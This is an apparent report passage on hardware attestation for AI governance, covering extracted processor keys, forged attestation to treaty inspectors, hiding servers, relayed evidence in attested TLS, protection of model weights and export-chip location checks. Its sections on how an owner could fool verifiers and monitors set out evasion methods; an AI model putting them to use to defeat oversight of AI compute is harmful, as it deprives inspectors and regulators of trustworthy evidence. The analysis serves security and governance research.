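- BuilderNet helps to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could read its secret settings and trade ahead of its users without detection.
- dstack runs containers inside TDX. The researchers broke the guarantees for every application that relies on it.
- On machines using dstack, the group passed Nvidia's attestation with evidence from a GPU in another computer. They ran a chat program for a language model with no TEE protection at all.

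The AI result shows that sound GPU protection is not enough. Even if a verifier requires the processor's signed quote to include the GPU's report, an owner with a stolen processor key could sign that quote too.

### What an owner can do with one key

Intel certifies a key for each processor, and that key certifies the attestation key, which signs quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's key and used it to certify attestation keys they had made themselves. A verifier who follows the certificates can trace them back to Intel, as with a genuine machine.

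The owner of such a key can claim that any machine, even one that does not exist, is running any software. An auditor's reference values do not prevent this, even if they are correct, because the owner can copy the expected hashes into a false report.

An owner who hides 100 servers from a treaty count could therefore have software answer the verifier in their place. If the software used one stolen key for all 100, a careful verifier might notice the same processor answering 100 times. To avoid this, the owner would have to extract a key from each server before moving it. The extraction equipment is reusable, so $1,000 of equipment spread over 100 servers would cost $10 per key, plus labour.

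A verifier could also suffer from a theft at a company it has never dealt with. Unless it keeps a list of the processors it expects, it will accept a key from any genuine chip, including one bought second-hand.

### How vendors recover

If a stolen key becomes known, the vendor can add it to a list of revoked keys. But if a flaw lets anyone extract keys from the same kind of processor, the vendor has to fix the flaw and then refuse machines without the fix. Intel calls this a TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components a verifier has to trust.

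1. Intel publishes new firmware with a higher security version number.
2. The owner installs it and, for some updates, has to restart the machine.
3. The machine gets a new attestation key for the new version. In the design that Anati and colleagues described, each attestation key belongs to one version of the processor's firmware.
4. Intel publishes signed data that marks machines with older versions as out of date.
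5. The verifier decides whether to refuse those machines.

The last two steps can take a long time. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that the company publishes new verification data when it discloses a flaw, but verifiers using the default setting receive it 12 months later. Intel started its 21st recovery, for flaws affecting TDX, on 10 February 2026, but verifiers using the default setting will not require those fixes until 10 February 2027.

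The delay has a practical purpose, since refusing every unpatched machine at once would cut off honest customers. Intel also postponed enforcement of an earlier update in 2022. *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, a notice on Intel's forum, cited feedback from partners and problems on some products. The new target was 18 April 2023 at the latest, more than 11 months after Intel published a security advisory from the same update.

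A verifier can also choose to accept machines that it knows are out of date. CyberLink did this with PowerDVD because it could hardly ask every user to install a BIOS update before watching a film. SGX.Fail extracted the attestation keys from an old PC with a known flaw and used them to forge an attestation. Although the attestation showed that the PC was out of date, CyberLink's server accepted it and sent back the keys for decrypting discs, which would let anyone play the discs without SGX.

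Recovery also depends on which part of the chip has failed. Intel notes that software or firmware updates can change some components of SGX but not the processor's logic. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for attesting small computers outside data centres, says that revoking a leaked root secret is infeasible if the manufacturer burned it into fuses without leaving room for a replacement. If the secret is in battery-backed memory, the manufacturer can erase it and write a new one.

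New keys would not have helped after TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors with a microcode update, so an owner who had extracted the old key could extract its replacement in the same way.

### When nobody reports the theft

All of this starts when somebody reports a flaw or notices a stolen key. Academic researchers publish the flaws they find because that is their job, but a state that had learned to sign false attestations would have strong reason to keep that secret.

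Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them in SGX enclaves, shows how much time an attacker may have. Every enclave held the same master key. Researchers reported the ÆPIC Leak flaw to Intel on 5 December 2021, and it became public on 9 August 2022. Secret Network stopped admitting new machines on 4 October, after the sgx.fail researchers warned its developers. Intel's recovery followed on 29 November, almost a year after the private report.

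By then the researchers had obtained the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the start of the current chain. They destroyed their copy after proving that they had it, but they could not find out whether anyone else had obtained the key. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before October had been vulnerable, but that figure did not cover attackers who had hidden their tracks. Someone who had joined before the network closed the gap could also finish the attack afterward.

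The same would apply to an inspection. If a verifier learned in 2028 that an owner could have forged attestations since 2026, it would have to doubt two years of records. New keys would protect only later records. The verifier could recheck the old ones only if it had kept other evidence, such as network traffic or power readings.

Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a single theft, but not from an owner who can steal each new key. Monitoring for unusual activity helps against thieves who sell access to thousands of people, but it would not detect a state using a stolen key to answer each challenge once, at the expected time.

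### Physical attacks and the threat model

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

The reply makes sense for a cloud service. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how TEEs separate the cloud company that runs the chip, the processor vendor that secures it and the customer that controls the data. A hospital that rents a server from Microsoft mainly needs protection from intruders and from Microsoft's own software and staff. Microsoft controls who enters its buildings, earns money from the hospital's trust and has little use for its data. The hospital can reasonably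 rely on Microsoft for physical security and on Intel for the rest.

An AI company under inspection is the party the verifier suspects, and it also occupies the building and employs the guards. If the verifier has to trust the owner not to attack the hardware, the attestation cannot prove anything against that owner. Intel and AMD did not design these cloud products for such a verifier, so the fault lies with anyone who treats them as ready for treaty verification, not with the two companies.

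Intel wrote in earlier documentation that SGX protected an enclave even against "external memory bus snoops", meaning someone reading the traffic between the processor and its memory. Intel gave up some of that protection in server versions. According to Chuang and colleagues, it did so to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. AI workloads need that capacity, so the change made TEEs useful for AI, but it also made them easier for the hardware's owner to attack.

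Intel sometimes responds to attacks that need physical access. In May 2022 it released firmware for an SGX flaw that an attacker could exploit only by physically probing the processor. Vendors could therefore defend against more such attacks if customers paid for it, but this would require new memory encryption in future chips. Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong protection with large amounts of memory needs more research.

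Some blockchain networks have already faced this problem because they let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, so the operators are strangers who could profit from cheating. After TEE.fail, several networks began checking that a machine was in a secure commercial data centre, or accepting only particular processors in known places. This restores the neutral host that Intel and AMD assume, but the networks have to give up the hope that hardware alone could replace trust in the operator. A treaty inspector has a harder task because the machines are supposed to be in the suspect's building.

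Inspectors could look for signs of tampering, as Ansari proposes, but they would have to monitor each chip throughout its life. An owner could extract the key and then remove the equipment used to do it. The stolen key would still work, so a clean inspection in June would not rule out a theft in March. Seals and cameras would have to be in place before the owner received the chip.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit, and tries to separate fixable problems from fundamental limitations. The record does not yet show that key extraction is fixable. WireTap worked on third-generation Xeon servers, and the same approach soon worked on the fourth and fifth generations and on Xeon 6. A chip that withstood well-funded attackers for several years would be good evidence that vendors had fixed the problem.

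Physically securing a data center does not prevent every attack. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that uses only software and does not require extracting a key. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, with a success rate of 100%. The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks does not cover Fabricked, so the protection failed even for the cloud customers they had in mind.

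### Evidence borrowed from a genuine machine

An owner may not need to steal a key if a genuine machine can produce the attestation for an altered one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on a study of attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attested TLS combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It should assure a user that the machine at the other end of the connection is the one that produced the attestation.

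Researchers found that an attacker could divert a user's connection so that the user checks a genuine server's evidence but sends encrypted data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems.

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw with a high severity rating. Sardar (2026) noted in slides for an IETF meeting that WireTap had no entry. An IETF working group is now using formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, as it writes a standard for attested connections.

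An inspector faces a similar danger, because a quote can prove that a certain chip measured certain software, but not that the chip did the work in question. An owner could keep a few compliant servers for answering challenges and do the forbidden work elsewhere. Protecting the keys better would not help, because every signature would be genuine. The inspector would need to know which key belongs to which physical machine and check that the work goes through that machine.

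### Ageing cryptography

The algorithms behind a signature can fail even if no chip leaks its key. The older TPM 1.2 uses SHA-1 for its registers and RSA for its signatures, and its owner cannot add other algorithms. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest software supplier could create such a pair, submit the harmless file for inspection and run the other one. An outsider could not use this method to imitate an existing program, because the attacker has to create both files together. The risk from suppliers matters more for AI than it did for most PCs, because the company under inspection often supplies its own software.

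TPM 2.0 was designed to work with different algorithms, and the Trusted Computing Group has added some that should resist quantum computers, but a chip already in a server may support only the older ones. If someone learned to forge the type of signature it uses, they could imitate every chip of that kind without physical access to any. The manufacturer could not fix this by revoking a few keys, and machines with keys fixed in hardware might need new chips.

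Moving to newer signatures also takes engineering work. *AMORT-V1* (November 2026), a design for industrial controllers with post-quantum attestation, does not use the TPM for every report. Restarting a controller with the TPM's protection against reused sequence numbers took 10.39 milliseconds, compared with 5.63 for a simpler restart. In tests with groups of up to 10,000 device identities, the designers could revoke one identity and give it a new key without affecting the others. That makes a planned replacement easier if the hardware supports the new algorithm.

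## Who owns the machine: owners, vendors and states in AI attestation

Stolen keys and borrowed evidence are a threat mainly when a machine's owner wants to deceive the verifier. In the dispute over PCs, the owner was usually a person at home and the verifier a large company. The owner of an AI server may be a cloud company trying to win customers, a hospital running a model under licence, or a laboratory that a rival state suspects of breaking a treaty. These owners could all buy the same hardware but have very different reasons to cheat.

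### A cloud company that wants its customers' trust

An attested AI service such as Apple's gives users some assurance of privacy and brings the company business from people who would otherwise keep their data to themselves. The company is free to stop attesting, though it would lose those customers, and users are free to withhold their questions if the evidence doesn't convince them.

The likeliest cheats are intruders and dishonest employees, though a government might order the company itself to cheat.

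Schoen's Owner Override lets a physically present owner report software that the machine is not running. It would be harmless here if users feared only intruders, because an intruder does not have the owner's credentials and the company has no reason to use them. But Apple and WhatsApp promise that even they cannot read a request. An override would ruin that promise, because users could not tell an honest report from a false one that the company had made under secret orders. A company that wants to make this promise therefore has a commercial reason to give up the override.

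### A customer running someone else's model

Some customers want to run a model on their own premises, perhaps because their connection is unreliable or because they don't want their data to leave the country. Microsoft's September 2026 post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* describes the risk to the model's developer. The weights are on machines that someone else owns, and an attacker may have physical access to them. The attacker could steal the stored file and its keys, or copy the weights from memory once a program had decrypted them.

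Confidential AI, a company that sells a remedy, puts the commercial problem more bluntly. A developer that has spent millions of dollars on a specialised model cannot just hand over the weights, because the customer could copy them and stop paying. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this procedure:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
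2. The developer gives the key to a broker, a program in its own confidential virtual machine, along with a policy. The policy names the program that may use the weights and the settings it must start with.
3. The customer starts that program in another confidential virtual machine, which sends the broker an attestation.
4. If the attestation matches the policy, the broker releases the key.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering requests.

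A customer who starts a different program, or the right program with different settings, has an encrypted file but no key. An ordinary attestation covers what a virtual machine loads at launch, so two containers that start later on the same machine would produce identical evidence, and either could request the other's secrets. Confidential AI therefore had to give each workload its own identity. It could not take that identity from the software that manages the containers, because the customer might control that software and make it report a false one.

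This is copy protection, with the developer in the film studio's position. The customer owns the machine and may use the weights on it, but must not be able to keep a copy. Owner Override would defeat this protection, because the customer could falsely report that the machine was running the approved program, receive the key and run a different program that wrote the weights to disk.

The argument of Microsoft's darknet paper, that one unprotected copy is enough, applies here too. If a developer has 50 customers and each has a 2% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The developer has some advantages over a film studio. Its customers are identifiable companies that it can sue, and a large model needs expensive hardware to run, so a leaked copy would spread less widely than a film. But a file worth millions of dollars justifies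 a much more expensive attack than a film does, and the customer can work on the machine for as long as it likes.

Microsoft recommends treating the release of weights and keys as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. This does little against a customer who has already copied the weights, because the copy needs no renewal. A lease works better when an intruder has altered an honest customer's machine. It also gives the developer power over the customer each time it runs out. A factory that has built its production line around a leased model is in much the same position as Anderson's law firm, whose files would open only in one company's program.

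It is hard to choose a lease length for machines without a connection. A ship that is out of contact for six weeks needs a lease of at least six weeks. If the developer finds a security hole in the ship's software on the second day, it can't revoke anything until the ship reconnects. Microsoft says such machines must be able to check themselves and should postpone risky operations when the hardware can't produce acceptable evidence.

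The customer is also a verifier. It needs to know that the model is the one it ordered, because a genuine, correctly attested machine can still load a poisoned model. Microsoft's post recommends evidence of where each component came from and how its maker built it. But the post also suggests that developers may want to protect the software that handles the weights as well as the weights themselves. Code that the customer could not read would then run on its premises, close to its data.

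Microsoft's best protection for the customer is a mediator, a simple program outside the model that applies fixed rules about what the model may do. The model can recommend opening a valve, but the valve opens only if the mediator's rules allow it. This works even if the developer keeps the model secret, as long as the customer can inspect the mediator. The customer could also cut the machine's network connection to prevent leaks, though a lease that must be renewed online would then expire.

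A customer can refuse all this before signing the contract and can choose a model whose weights anyone may download. A customer who refuses after signing loses the model.

### A data centre under suspicion

A state or rival company that checks a data centre has to assume that the owner may want to deceive it. The owner might hide servers or sign false reports with extracted keys, and a chip vendor could help. The verifier might cheat too, by using the inspection to steal secrets. The owner also gains little from attestation unless it gets something in return, such as the right to check the other side.

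A state can refuse to sign a treaty, but a company may have to comply once its government has signed. Owner Override would defeat verification here too, because the party under suspicion could falsely report a permitted workload whenever it liked.

| | Customer checks a cloud service | Developer checks a customer's machine | Rival checks a data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains | Both | The developer, and the customer if it could not otherwise get the model | The verifier, and the owner if the checks are mutual |
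| Who might cheat | Intruders and staff, or the owner under orders | The customer, or a developer that hides code | The owner, its chip vendor or the verifier |
| Who can refuse | Both | The customer, most easily before signing | A state, but often not the company |
| Effect of Owner Override | Harmless against intruders, but it ruins a promise that binds the owner | Fatal to the purpose | Fatal to the purpose |

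### What could replace the override

Schoen wanted to protect owners from coercion by letting them misreport their machine's software. Without that remedy, coercion is just as much of a problem, so owners need some other defence.

The simplest is a contract or treaty that specifies what the verifier may ask. It could limit the questions to the number of chips and the versions of certain programs, and require both sides to agree to any addition. Hardware could enforce part of this by responding only to named verifiers, much as Schoen suggested for business partners. But formal consent does little to protect an owner who has no realistic alternative, which was Schoen's complaint about PCs.

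Both sides could also inspect the hardware. The verifier needs to know that the hardware reports everything in the agreement, and the owner needs to know that it reports nothing else. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor the instructions and data going to and from an AI chip. They recommend basing it on an open-source design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Each side could read the design before agreeing to it, although neither could be sure that the factory had followed it. A single processor is easier to protect than many small ones, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

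Alternatively, the owner could have the right to withdraw openly. The hardware would let the owner stop attesting at any time but never attest falsely. This preserves more of the owner's control than a contract does, and unlike Owner Override, it leaves the verifier's evidence intact. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets a state withdraw on three months' notice.

AI would need stricter terms. The data centre with 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example needs only about 28 hours to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. If the owner could switch off attestation on the day it gave notice, it might violate the treaty before the other side had arranged a meeting. Monitoring would have to continue throughout the notice period, or the GPUs would have to stay off.

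### Location checks on exported chips

Governments are already arguing about a version of the third arrangement without a treaty. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has few ways to find out where a chip goes after it is sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

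Several members of Congress want AI chips to help enforce export controls. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products. On 15 May, eight representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters (2025), it would require makers of AI chips to include location-verification technology in them before they are exported.

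One way to verify a GPU's location is to time its reply. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a GPU a random challenge, and the GPU signs it and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the correct answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the GPU can be at most 1,000 kilometres away (or 1,500, if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum). A GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in time. A slow answer doesn't show that the GPU is far away, because networks are often slow. The method depends on the GPU's key staying secret, since an owner who had extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

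The bill does not require this method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department could choose from about four kinds of check, and any one would be enough.

| Check | What the verifier relies on | How an owner might cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit or inventory at the approved site | Auditors who count the chips | Bring the chips back for an announced visit |
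| Statement from the company | The company's honesty and fear of penalties | Lie |
| Signal from the chip | The chip's key and the timing of its reply | Extract the key |

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, whereas some nuclear inspections are unannounced. The committee's version also gives Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the first checks, instead of the original 180 days. Stronger checks might not come for four years. Companies would also have to report any chip whose location the check failed to confirm, including cases of suspected tampering, so an owner could not avoid notice just by keeping a chip offline.

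The Chip Security Act has moved slowly. In June 2026 one of its sponsors, Huizenga (2026), drafted a similar provision as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have the Commerce Department study ways to detect chips "illegally diverted or accessed". In July the Senate was expected to add the Act to its own defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. Semafor reported White House opposition in August. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, with a final text due in December, so the Act was still a proposal at the start of December.

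The word "accessed" in Huizenga's draft points to a gap in location checks. A chip can stay in the approved building while a forbidden customer rents it over the internet. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports a Commerce Department rule from November that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

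### China's questions and Nvidia's answers

Chinese regulators responded to the American proposals within weeks. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip the company sold in China. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the regulator asked for explanations and supporting documents.

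According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator relied largely on statements by Americans. Lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. This is weak evidence of a back door in the H20, but quite good evidence that a proposal to monitor exported chips can make foreign buyers distrust chips that nobody has modified.

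Nvidia replied publicly in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its GPUs contain any of these and argues that they never should. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip designed to let the American government recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its built-in access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, but it accepts optional software that the user controls.

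People in this dispute often confuse remote shutdown with location reporting. A GPU can sign a reply to a timing challenge without giving anyone the power to switch it off. Nvidia's arguments are strongest against remote shutdown, and they apply to location reports only if the owner cannot refuse to send them.

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced opt-in software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Converge Digest (2026) reports that the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free to owners of NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs. The owner installs a small program on each server to send data to NVIDIA's cloud. According to NVIDIA, the service includes attestation checks and an inventory of GPUs by site. TechSpot says it also shows the GPUs' physical locations.

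A smuggler would not install Fleet Intelligence, but a cloud company might find it useful for assuring a regulator that its chips had not moved. It therefore belongs with the first arrangement, in which the owner wants to convince someone. It would become part of the third if a government made it compulsory.

Stronger checks now seem technically possible, though the chip industry has questioned this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that Nvidia has described software for location checks as "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the bill's measures, according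 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Foster's account is the only evidence of the conversation, since nobody put it in writing and Nvidia did not comment. None of this shows that the checks would withstand an owner who could extract keys.

Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate. That would come much closer to the remote shutdown that worried the Chinese regulator, because whoever issued the licences could decline to renew them.

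### Whose signature a rival can accept

Intel, AMD and Nvidia hold the root keys that certify the chips in AI servers, and Intel, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google run services that check attestation evidence. All five companies are American, which may reassure a hospital choosing a cloud provider but will not reassure a state that distrusts the American government.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and both have data centres full of Nvidia GPUs. An American inspector in China can give some weight to an attestation report whose certificates lead to Nvidia's root key. A Chinese inspector in Texas has less reason to trust the same kind of report, because Nvidia is subject to American law. With Nvidia's help, an American laboratory could present certificates for chips that did not exist. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates of Chinese-owned GPUs, so that GPUs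 no one had tampered with would fail their checks.

Chips from Huawei would reverse the problem, because the American inspector would have no reason to trust Huawei's signature. Requiring signatures from two vendors, as Apple does for some of its servers, would not help much either. Two companies are less likely to be dishonest together, but one government could give orders to both.

The inspecting state could attach its own security module to each server. It could then trust the module's signature, but the module would still depend on the AI chip for information about the work, and the owner would worry that the module was a listening device. Cankaya's network taps avoid some of these difficulties because each side relies on its own equipment.

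Anderson warned in 2003 that a single point of control over trusted computing would be like requiring everyone to use the same bank or lawyer. Nvidia makes a related argument when it calls kill switches single points of failure. Nvidia's root key gives it less power than a kill switch would, since someone who misused the key could deceive a verifier but could not stop a GPU.

Licensing hardware would add that power. Ansari describes another design by Petrie, with thousands of small circuits spread across a chip. Each one counts down an allowance of computation, then blocks essential functions until it receives a new signed licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In a treaty, the important question would be who held the signing key. If both states had to sign each licence, neither could permit a violation alone, but either could shut down the other's chips by refusing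 to sign.

### Whether states can bargain as PC owners could not

A PC owner who disliked the TPM could switch it off or buy another computer, but one owner's choice would not have influenced manufacturers. The inspectable host system that Google developed with Apple suggests that large AI customers have more influence. States can also keep a vendor out of their market. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Beijing urged Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chips, especially for government work.

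That shows a large state can refuse a chip, but not that it can get better terms. The H20 was also fairly easy to refuse because it was not Nvidia's best chip. If the smuggling estimate is even roughly right, Chinese buyers went to considerable trouble to get more advanced American chips despite the root keys. A small country that depends on imported chips has even less bargaining power.

A contract would be better evidence of a state's power over vendors than a boycott. A state might make a large order conditional on the right to add its own root certificate, read the firmware's source code, cut open chips of its own choosing and verify the rest without using the vendor's services. If it could still exercise those rights after a serious political dispute, Anderson's warning would have much less force for states than it had for PC owners. If buyers instead accepted compulsory location checks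 or operating licences that they had openly opposed, their size would have made little difference. A state might also avoid relying on vendors by making its own chips, but its rivals would then have no reason to accept the chips' signatures.
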